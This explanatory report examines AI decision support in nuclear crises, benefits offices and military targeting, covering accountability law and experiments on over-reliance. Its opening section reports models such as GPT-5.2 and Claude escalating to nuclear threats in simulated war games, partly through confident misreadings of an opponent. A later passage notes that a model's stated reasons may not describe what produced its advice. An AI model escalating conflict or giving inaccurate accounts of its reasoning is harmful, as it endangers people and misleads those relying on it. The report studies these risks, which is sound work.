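Speed is one way that bad advice can lead to a wider war. American military doctrine has long held that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has an advantage, and Drinkall notes that defence officials promote AI partly for this reason. If one government can prepare a strike in an hour, its rival may feel that it has less than an hour to respond. Payne's games suggest that such pressure affects models too. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline and won six of eight when there was one, largely because it became far more willing to escalate. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

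Escalation can also occur when a model confidently misreads its opponent. In one game, Claude was close to victory and concluded that GPT-5.2's "resolve may be cracking" because GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Accidents made such mistakes more likely because the opponent saw the attack but could not know it was unintended.

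The danger grows if both sides' systems misread in the same direction. Suppose each side tries only to match the other's last move, but its system overstates that move's hostility by 20%. A first move of 10 on some scale of hostility draws a reply of 12, then one of 14.4, and the tenth reply is about 62. If only one side has the faulty system, the tenth reply is about 25. Diplomats would have ten days to notice the pattern if replies came a day apart, but only ten hours if they came an hour apart.

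However, similar systems need not lead to war. When Payne had Claude play against itself, the game included a nuclear campaign and ended in seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. Each result comes from a single game, but together they suggest that the systems' tendencies matter more than their similarity.

### How models could make a crisis safer

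Faster staff work can also give leaders more time. If a model prepares a briefing in one hour instead of six, a president who must answer by evening gains five hours to consult allies or call the other side. This benefit disappears if the government uses the time saved to act sooner.

Models could also help governments prepare for crises. Human war games are expensive and rare, and Lamparth and colleagues suggest that simulated ones could let states test many more ways to deter an attack or avoid an unintended war. During a crisis, a model could describe how a defensive move might look to the other side. In one of Payne's games, Claude de-escalated after reasoning that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike.

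The models that Jensen and colleagues tested were already cautious on some nuclear questions, advising states against acquiring nuclear weapons in at least 99% of answers. They were much less consistent about arms control, where GLM, a Chinese model, declined to cooperate in 72% of answers and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 56%.

### What nuclear powers have promised

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without the force of a treaty, and it created no inspections. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still counted the United States and China among seven nuclear-armed states that have made such a commitment in some form, along with Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Their count does not include North Korea or Israel.

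Outsiders would find it hard to check whether a government was keeping this promise, because they cannot see how its leaders reach decisions. They could not rely on testing the software either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that no existing method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

The promise also covers only the final decision. A model could still summarise the intelligence, judge whether the enemy is about to attack or draft the list of responses. As in targeting, a leader can then choose from a list that leaves out the best option.

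## Who answers when advised decisions go wrong

Requiring a person to make the final decision may not settle who is to blame if it goes wrong. A president who chooses from a model's list of options, or a caseworker who signs its recommendation, may have little idea how the model produced the advice and little time to question it. An accountability gap exists when harm was done but no person can fairly or practically be made to answer for it. Philosophers disagree about whether AI creates such gaps, and the law treats schools and benefits offices very differently from armies.

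### What the caseworker knew and could do

Suppose a language model drafts decisions, with reasons, for the benefits office that misread the cleaner's two paydays in one month. The draft in her case recommends stopping the benefit. It cites the right rule and reads well, but it leaves out her phone call. The caseworker signs it. He has 60 files to finish that day, which gives him seven and a half minutes for each, and reading a call transcript takes 20 minutes. The office knows from a trial that about 5% of the drafts are wrong.

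Whether it is fair to blame him depends on what he knew, what he could control and what his duties were. He knew that some drafts were wrong, but nothing in the wording showed that this was one of them. He could have refused to sign or opened this transcript, but reading all 60 would have taken 20 hours. He had a duty to make sure the decision was right, but his managers also required him to finish the pile.

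All three are matters of degree. If he had handled 15 files a day, he would have had time to read every transcript, and most people would blame him much more.

### Machines that nobody fully controls

The argument that machines create responsibility gaps predates language models. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the ordinary way of dividing blame between a maker and a user. The user learns from a manual or common knowledge what a product will do, and from then on is in control of it. A user who burns down the house with a candle is responsible, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes.

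A machine that keeps learning after it is sold upsets this arrangement, because neither side can predict what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to show that waiting times will improve overall, but could not have foreseen that wait. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody can justly be blamed for some of the harm they do.

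The benefits office differs from Matthias's examples in two ways. Its language model probably doesn't learn while in use, since the vendor normally changes the model's internal numbers only in an update. The model is still hard to predict, but the office can at least test the version it uses. The office also has caseworkers to check the output. Matthias rejected this solution for a machine that detects lung cancer, because the machine was meant for places with no expert. In the benefits office, a responsibility gap arises only if the caseworkers can't really check the output, and that depends largely on the workload their managers set.

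Matthias also argues that knowing a machine's error rate doesn't help, because a statistic about lifts in general doesn't guarantee how any one lift will behave. This is true of predicting individual errors but less convincing about blame. The office can't tell which drafts will be wrong, but at a 5% error rate it can expect about three wrong ones on each caseworker's desk every day. A manager who knows this and still allows seven and a half minutes per file knows enough to be responsible for the result.

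In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He argues that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe the dead and their relatives at least that. He then imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asks who should be put on trial.

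The programmers may have warned the buyer about the risk, and they can't control the choices of a system built to choose for itself. The commander is a better candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and is responsible when they do. But Sparrow thinks the comparison weakens as the weapon makes more of the decisions. Putting the machine on trial would be pointless unless it could suffer from its punishment. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are not fully responsible for them, and concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

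Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval avoids the problem in the short to medium term, but he adds that a version of it returns when a fighter pilot relies on an AI display to tell friend from enemy. His argument is weaker in this case, which is the closest to today's decision-support systems. A display that misidentifies an aircraft is more like a faulty instrument than a soldier with his own aims, and air forces have long investigated faulty instruments. Sparrow also accepts that every war includes some deaths for which nobody is to blame. He objects to weapons that make such deaths typical, and it is far from clear that advice to a human commander does so.

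### Blaming the nearest person

*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, an experiment in the US, Japan and Germany, found that people in all three countries were willing to hold humans responsible for harm done by AI systems under their supervision. This finding does not establish whether they are right to do so.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that blame often falls on the wrong person. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, an operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

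One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps because they believed there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the level they needed, so they inferred it from another tank and were misled. Managers had also put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks because they did not want to stop the reactor. Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error.

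Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does and the handover still goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

Elish's cases show how an operator can become a "moral crumple zone," taking the blame for a system's failure, but they don't show how often this happens. She doesn't claim that operators are blameless, and she notes that automation has made flying much safer. The person nearest the failure doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits and press reports focused on the manufacturer and its software. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had already traced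 it over months of inquiries by the time the accidents became public.

The caseworker could easily become one. His name is on the letter, while the decision to allow seven and a half minutes per file may be recorded in a budget document that no inquiry asks for. Because he could have opened the transcript with one click, people will always be able to say that he should have.

Military operators may face the opposite incentive. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, cite the argument that someone who overrides a system will be blamed personally if the override goes wrong, whereas someone who follows bad advice can blame the AI. Elish expects crumple zones mainly after highly publicised accidents, so her account need not contradict this one. An operator who follows the system is probably safe from blame while its errors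 stay small and unpublicised, but exposed to it once one reaches the news. Such publicity is rare, so the everyday incentive is to follow the advice.

### Four kinds of responsibility

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that people who debate "the" responsibility gap often mean different things. They distinguish four gaps, and the benefits office could have all of them.

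| Kind of responsibility | What it requires | How it could fail in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone deserves blame for the harm | Everyone involved has a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | People can explain their reasons to one another | The caseworker can't tell the cleaner why the draft ignored her call |
| Public accountability | Officials can justify their actions to a court, parliament or similar body | The vendor keeps the workings of its product secret |
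| Active responsibility | People recognise their duty to prevent harm and act on it | Managers measure only speed, and engineers leave accuracy to the office |

Matthias and Sparrow wrote about the first row. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before machines could learn, because many people each contribute a little to a bad result. Robodebt produced one with simple averaging. AI makes the problem worse by adding more contributors and making the process harder to understand.

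Public accountability suffers when decisions move away from people citizens can see. Caseworkers used to have wide discretion and met the people whose cases they decided. In a computerised office, much of that discretion passes to IT specialists who turn the rules into software and analysts who supply the data. Many of them work for private contractors, and some contractors have been unable or unwilling to explain the failures of systems that American states used to allocate welfare.

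A language model also changes the second kind of gap. Writing in 2021, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci gave the example of a doctor who can't explain a diagnosis because the system offers no intelligible reasons. The caseworker who asks a language model why it recommended stopping the benefit will get a clear answer at once, but that answer may not describe what produced the recommendation. He could then pass on a false explanation in good faith, and neither he nor the cleaner would notice that anything was missing.

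### Whether there is a gap at all

Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates gaps in responsibility. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as two possibilities. If the harm can be traced to a human, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If it can't, and machines are not the kind of thing that can deserve blame, nobody deserves it and it is a mistake to demand a culprit. Danaher himself thinks some gaps are real and even welcome.

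Tigard's argument is neat, but it mainly concerns blame. Even if nobody deserved blame, the cleaner would still have lost her income and not been told why, and she would probably care more about both than about finding a culprit.

Other critics think there is nearly always someone to hold responsible. Himmelreich (2019) argues, against Matthias and Sparrow, that commanders who use autonomous weapons do have control over what the machine does, and more generally that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. In *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Wood says that in almost every military case some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy the system and for what follows. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), Wood compares people who use such systems to dog handlers, who can't predict everything a dog will do but know its habits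 and are responsible for bringing it into a crowd.

This reply works well for the benefits office. Its head chose the tool, knew about the 5% and set the workload, so the head deserves most of the blame. The caseworker would deserve more if he had been given enough time and had ignored a warning. The reply is weaker when everyone behaved reasonably. Suppose the office had tested the model thoroughly and given its staff an hour for every file, and one wrong draft still got through. The head would still have chosen the tool, but it is hard to say what the head did wrong.

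In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener answers that case by separating being answerable from being to blame. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be appalling if he said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the driver owes the parents an account of what happened because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against.

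By this test, harm from AI leaves too many answerable people instead of too few. The engineers, testers, regulators and users of a self-driving lorry may all have helped cause a crash that they had a duty to guard against. Likewise, the caseworker, his manager and the vendor would all owe the cleaner an explanation, even if none of them was at fault. The practical difficulty is that each of them can suggest she ask the others. Kiener's kind of responsibility also doesn't oblige anyone to pay her.

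Human decisions are less transparent than these comparisons with AI can imply. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the conditions of knowledge and control a "red herring", because cognitive science shows that people often fail to meet them even when no machine is involved. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) makes a similar point about officers under stress, and adds that AI can "sharpen" a commander's accountability by recording what information was considered and which options were rejected.

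A log could help establish who is responsible for a decision if it records the right things. It might show that a caseworker approved a draft after 40 seconds without opening the transcript. If it doesn't also show that he had 59 other files that day, it will mostly help his managers blame him.

On the whole, the critics have the stronger argument about advised decisions. Matthias and Sparrow wrote about machines that act without anyone's approval, whereas somebody has to buy a decision-support system, decide who will check its output and give them time to do so. Usually, someone could fairly be asked to answer for those choices. But the injured person often has no way to find out who that is and make them respond, and providing one is largely a matter for the law.

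### The law in schools and public offices

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. In education these include deciding admissions, marking work and detecting cheating during tests, though arguably not checking homework essays for it. In government they include judging whether someone qualifies for a public benefit and helping to examine asylum claims.

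The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Public bodies must also assess how such a system is likely to affect people's rights before using it. Someone harmed by a significant decision based on the system's output can generally demand a clear explanation of the part the system played.

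These duties would shift attention from the caseworker's signature to his working conditions. A court could ask whether giving him seven and a half minutes per file counts as support. Its answer would not show whether this kind of oversight catches errors.

The Act also has an exception that could matter a great deal for language models. A system used in one of these areas can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. The cleaner's case gives reason to doubt a vendor who says that a tool for summarising interviews only prepares the file, since the whole error in that case lay in what the draft left out.

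Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as education and public benefits.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, and a national law can permit such decisions if it includes safeguards. European data-protection authorities have said that a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. An office therefore can't avoid the rule just by having a caseworker sign its decisions.

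In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. By the same reasoning, a system's draft that caseworkers nearly always sign could count as the decision, though this would be hard to prove from approval records alone.

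Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but relaxed its rules on automated decisions in 2025. British organisations can now make more kinds of decision automatically, provided that people can contest the result and have a human review it. The stricter rules still apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", so a British caseworker's lawyer would also argue about whether there was any.

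Ordinary law can work without special rules for AI, as it did in Orion Newby's case against Adelphi University. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had received incorrect information about bereavement fares from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. An institution that communicates with the public through a machine will probably find it hard to deny responsibility for the machine's output. But someone still has to bring the case, and few people will do so over a small benefit.

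### The law in a headquarters

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A model that summarises files could therefore be subject to the high-risk rules in a benefits office but exempt from them in a targeting cell.

The main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive does not cover software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They argue that policymakers have paid such software less attention because they presume it leaves human judgement intact.

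Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 made much the same complaint. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, according to Military Times.

The laws of war still apply to whoever approves a strike, whatever software they used. Commanders must take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. Amoroso and colleagues argue that Israel's reported use of Lavender breached this duty. According to the press reports they rely on, the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. They say an army that knows this accepts the virtual certainty of attacking people it may not lawfully attack. In their view, this would make the state responsible and could make individuals guilty of war crimes.

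They treat the error rate as proof that commanders knew what would happen, whereas Matthias thought that a statistic could not make anyone responsible. They seem right that knowing the error rate counts as knowledge of what would happen. But every method of choosing targets produces mistakes, so a 10% rate can't establish whether the commanders are responsible without evidence about what further checks were possible and how often other methods fail.

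Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems. A specific person in the chain of command would be accountable for every engagement in which AI helped generate the target. Operators would have to review each target carefully at every stage, and the military would keep readable records of the system's reasoning. Naming someone in advance would make it clear who must answer. But the rule could also create a crumple zone if the named officer has no say over how many targets arrive each hour or how old the intelligence is. It would be fairer if it named the person who controls the rate at which targets arrive.

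American records may not show whether AI was involved in civilian deaths. The Pentagon has to report to Congress each year on civilian casualties, but the law doesn't specifically require it to say whether AI contributed. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed at the hearing that it should. The Pentagon would first have to rebuild some of its ability to investigate. Its inspector general found in May that it had lost or reassigned staff who worked on civilian harm, stopped funding a platform for the data, and stopped convening the senior committee in charge.

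### What contracts pass on

Contracts now serve much of the purpose that Matthias assigned to the operating manual. A vendor states what its product does and warns that it can be wrong, and the customer accepts responsibility for its use. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, required users to check output for accuracy and prohibited them from using output about a person to make important decisions about that person, including educational ones. The terms also generally limited OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous year. A teacher who marks essays with a personal account under such terms can claim very little from the company if the marks are wrong.

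Large customers can negotiate better terms, but they may still disagree with the vendor about what they bought, as seems to have happened with Maven before the Minab strike. A contract that clearly specified who checks the age of each record might have exposed that misunderstanding earlier. Public bodies also need a contractual right to inspect the system and its records, or they may be unable to explain their own decisions.

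The AI Act will limit how far vendors and customers can shift duties between themselves. If a school turns a general-purpose chatbot into a marking tool, the school may legally become the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's much heavier obligations. Many schools would not expect this, and few could meet those obligations.

A contract also does not protect people who did not sign it. The Australian government got part of its money back from Deloitte because it was the customer. The cleaner is not the vendor's customer, so she would have to rely on the office or on general law. New EU rules on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let injured people claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. They cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of a benefit that someone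 should have received.

Some vendors also forbid certain uses by contract. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over two such limits, which barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop the limits. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

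The Pentagon and Anthropic each had a serious argument about who should answer for military decisions. The Pentagon held that an elected government and its commanders are accountable for how the country fights, and that a private supplier should not have a veto over lawful operations. Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that the law has not kept up with the surveillance AI makes possible. A vendor that knows its product's weaknesses has some duty to act on them, but voters can't remove its executives, and a competitor may accept the terms it refused.

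Neither of Anthropic's two limits prohibited decision support, so American commanders could use Claude to help rank targets in Iran as long as a person approved each strike.

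## Which safeguards change what people do

Requiring a person to approve each strike or benefit decision protects people only if the approver can recognise bad advice. A good safeguard makes people follow wrong advice less often without making them reject right advice much more often, and it is quick enough that staff keep using it. Very few trials have measured all three.

### Requiring a human reviewer

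Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies expect. An agency can answer critics of a flawed system by promising that an official will review its output. The promise makes the system acceptable even though the official misses most of the errors, and the official may take the blame that belongs to the agency or the vendor.

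Green wrote about scoring tools before ChatGPT existed, but the argument applies at least as well to fluent written advice. In the earlier worked example, reviewers lowered the accuracy of a system that was right 95% of the time.

Green acknowledges the main evidence against a sweeping version of this argument. At the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline, staff who had other information about each family caught many of a faulty tool's errors.

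Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security", and adds that human control is sometimes the greater danger. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely, though they still monitor the launch and remain responsible for the aircraft. But a catapult launch is a narrow task that the Navy can test repeatedly, whereas a language model may receive a different kind of request every hour.

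Kahn wants armed forces to rely more on testing, training and doctrine, which they can impose on their staff more easily than a company can on its customers. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. An agency could adopt the system only after public review and democratic approval. This seems a sensible burden of proof for a benefits office, but much of the evidence about a targeting system would be secret, so the public couldn't review it.

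### Committing to an answer first

People can write down their own answer before they see the system's. A caseworker who has already written "continue the benefit" will at least notice that the system's draft recommends stopping it. This is one kind of cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before accepting its advice. According to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do for single, separate decisions.

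Cognitive forcing doesn't always work. The same review describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. In the hiring experiment, everyone committed to a choice before seeing the AI's advice, yet those who then saw its reasoning still deferred to it too much. That experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so committing first may have reduced this deference without eliminating it.

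How much time this adds depends on the task. Deciding whether an aircraft is friendly before seeing the system's answer takes seconds. An asylum official would have to read the whole transcript before opening the AI summary, and would lose most of the 23 minutes the summary is supposed to save. Offices could reserve the method for short judgements or a random sample of cases. They should also check whether staff start sticking to their first answers when the system is right.

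### Questions that prompt reflection

Software can also question people after they have seen the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people in Britain and the US review plans and drafts written by GPT-4o. The five tasks included tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried through into the draft.

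One group took short quizzes on what the plan's steps assumed. Another picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth had no questions. The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the "what if" group accepted the most, but neither differed significantly from the group without questions. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound drafts, though this could have been chance. All four groups reported similar mental effort, which is encouraging but doesn't show how much time the questions took.

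A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first by linking the assumptions quiz to less accurate reviews than having no questions. But it also reverses the finding that people did worse on faulty drafts, so Ghosh and colleagues may have coded the outcome the wrong way round. If they did, the quiz helped more than the main comparison suggests. For now, the experiment is weak evidence for reflection prompts. GPT-4o also wrote the quiz questions, and a model that overlooks an assumption in its plan may overlook it in the quiz too.

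The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, tested a Gemini chatbot instructed to encourage reflection instead of giving answers. In the experiments, reported in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 British and American adults faced decisions that people often get wrong. One group had no AI, a second could consult an ordinary Gemini chatbot, a third had to consult it, and a fourth had to consult the version that encouraged reflection.

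In one scenario, people had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and then a library offered them a better room for free. Money already spent should not affect the choice, but people without AI were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel if they had paid £300 than if they had paid £30. Compulsory ordinary advice reduced the gap to 16 points, while the reflective version had no significant effect. Ordinary advice also worked better than the reflective version in another scenario, about a taxi driver who had been unlucky on the better of two routes. The reflective version did make people more consistent across two similar moral dilemmas.

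Ordinary advice from a chatbot didn't always help. When a magazine offered a poor-value subscription to make a more expensive one look attractive, the chatbot could identify the trick and still recommend the more expensive subscription. People who had to consult the chatbot were more susceptible to the trick than those without AI.

The reflective version also took longer, with a median of 9 minutes 48 seconds compared with 5 minutes 59 seconds without AI, partly because each reply took up to ten seconds to appear. Only 65% of the reflective group finished, against 94% of the group without AI, so those who finished may not have been comparable across the two groups. BIT tested common errors of human judgement and did not plant wrong advice, so its results can't show whether reflection reduces over-reliance. When participants later faced similar decisions without AI, those who had used it showed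 no lasting benefit.

### Sources, contradictions and stated doubt

An answer can also come with material that helps people check it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults hard factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

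| Shown with the answer | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Minutes per question, right advice | Minutes per question, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

People often followed more of the wrong advice than the right because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the differences between rows are more informative than the percentages. Explanations led people to follow more of both the right and the wrong advice, while sources helped them tell the two apart.

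Chatbots normally explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with sources. When sources were added, people followed wrong advice less often (by 5.9 percentage points) and right advice slightly more often (by 1.7 points), but took 13 to 23 seconds longer per question. Removing the explanation and keeping the sources would lead people to follow wrong advice even less often, but they would also follow right advice less often. By the accuracy formula, sources alone would produce more right answers than sources with an explanation only if the system were right less than about 57% of the time.

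Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Across all questions with sources, people took about twice as long when they opened one. More careful people may have opened sources more often, which could explain some of the difference in accuracy. The links were real and mostly accurate, and an office can't assume that its own system's links will be.

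*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. A link that opens at the relevant sentence of an interview should therefore help more than one that opens a 50-page transcript.

People were also less likely to follow wrong advice when the explanation visibly contradicted itself. For example, one of Theta's wrong answers said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed 69.7% of wrong advice with a contradiction like this, which is still worryingly high, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight contradictions. But the contradictions arose naturally and only in wrong answers,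 so the experiment can't show how often people would reject a right answer because of a minor slip.

In 2023, some of the same researchers had tested the effect of an AI saying it was unsure. In their experiment, 404 Americans answered medical questions, and most of them saw AI answers that were wrong half the time. When the AI began some answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% when it always sounded confident, and they took no longer. Their agreement with the AI fell by about six points. Because accuracy rose by more than agreement fell, people were probably rejecting more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

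An impersonal phrase such as "It's unclear, but" had a smaller effect than first-person doubt, and that effect could have been due to chance. People without AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet, did at least as well as any group that used AI. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, so vendors may be reluctant to add it. Expressing doubt helps only if the system does so when its answers are likely to be wrong, and language models' internal signals of error are only moderately accurate.

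### Training and warning signals

Institutions often respond to over-reliance with AI training, but there is little evidence that it works. In the earlier diagnosis trial, faulty advice still misled doctors who had received twenty hours of training, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but their military training is only one possible reason.

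Knowledge of the subject may protect people more than knowledge of AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that the odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among those with more radiology training. The sample is too small to establish the size of the difference.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a warning signal could help doctors who already had AI training. The researchers randomly assigned 72 doctors to see ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations with or without a behavioural nudge, a small change to the screen meant to influence their choices. The doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three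 of them.

The nudge showed doctors how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests. It also rated each recommendation with a number and a coloured light, based on the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, red meant that this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was higher but below 100%, and green meant that all three models were completely confident.

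Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. This is the best evidence here that a change to the screen can help professionals. But the score combines results for patients with faulty advice and patients with sound advice, so it doesn't show whether doctors rejected more errors, made better use of good advice, or both. Everyone worked in a session of about 75 minutes, so the result gives little indication of how much time or effort the nudge would take in a busy clinic.

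The lights could also fail to flag errors that a model makes naturally. Other models may miss these more often than planted errors, because models often make similar mistakes. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. If all three shared its mistake, doctors would see a green light beside wrong advice and might check it less.

### Checks an organisation can run

An organisation should test staff and system together before deployment, because staff can still make poor decisions with a good system. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which GPT-4 did well alone but did not significantly improve the reasoning of doctors who could use it. A benefits office could give the same past cases to caseworkers with and without the tool, include some faulty drafts from the tool, and record what the caseworkers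 decide and how long they take. There is good evidence that such trials reveal problems, but not that organisations make fewer mistakes after running them.

Monitoring can continue once a system is in use. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from two groups of doctors, only one of which had a chatbot's help in consultations. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes could also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot or if its assessments usually matched theirs, so this check can't show whether doctors relied on it appropriately.

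The other organisational measures are mostly recommendations. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors in a system's output to see whether reviewers catch them. This could expose careless reviewing that approval records don't show. If reviewers miss too many planted errors, managers can give them a break, different work or more training.

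An office needs a fair number of planted errors to estimate how reliably reviewers catch them. If one caseworker catches 16 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. Pooling results across a department would give a more precise figure and make it less tempting to punish individuals. The planted errors must resemble real ones, and before a letter goes out, the office must remove any that reviewers missed. It should also check how often the same reviewers reject sound advice, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

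Logging overrides takes fewer resources, but the override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If it falls from 5% to 1%, the system may have improved, or staff may have stopped disagreeing with it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. An independent team would then have to re-examine samples of both overrides and approvals to find out which were right. Such records are also a form of workplace surveillance, and if managers set a target for overrides, staff can meet it by rejecting good advice.

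Protecting review time seems necessary, though the evidence is indirect. Green told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Reviewers can't benefit from a source they have no time to open. But more time may not be enough, because in Shaw and Nave's main comparison, people without a time limit followed wrong advice about as often as people with 30 seconds per problem. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and to keep anyone who benefits from an approval out of the review.

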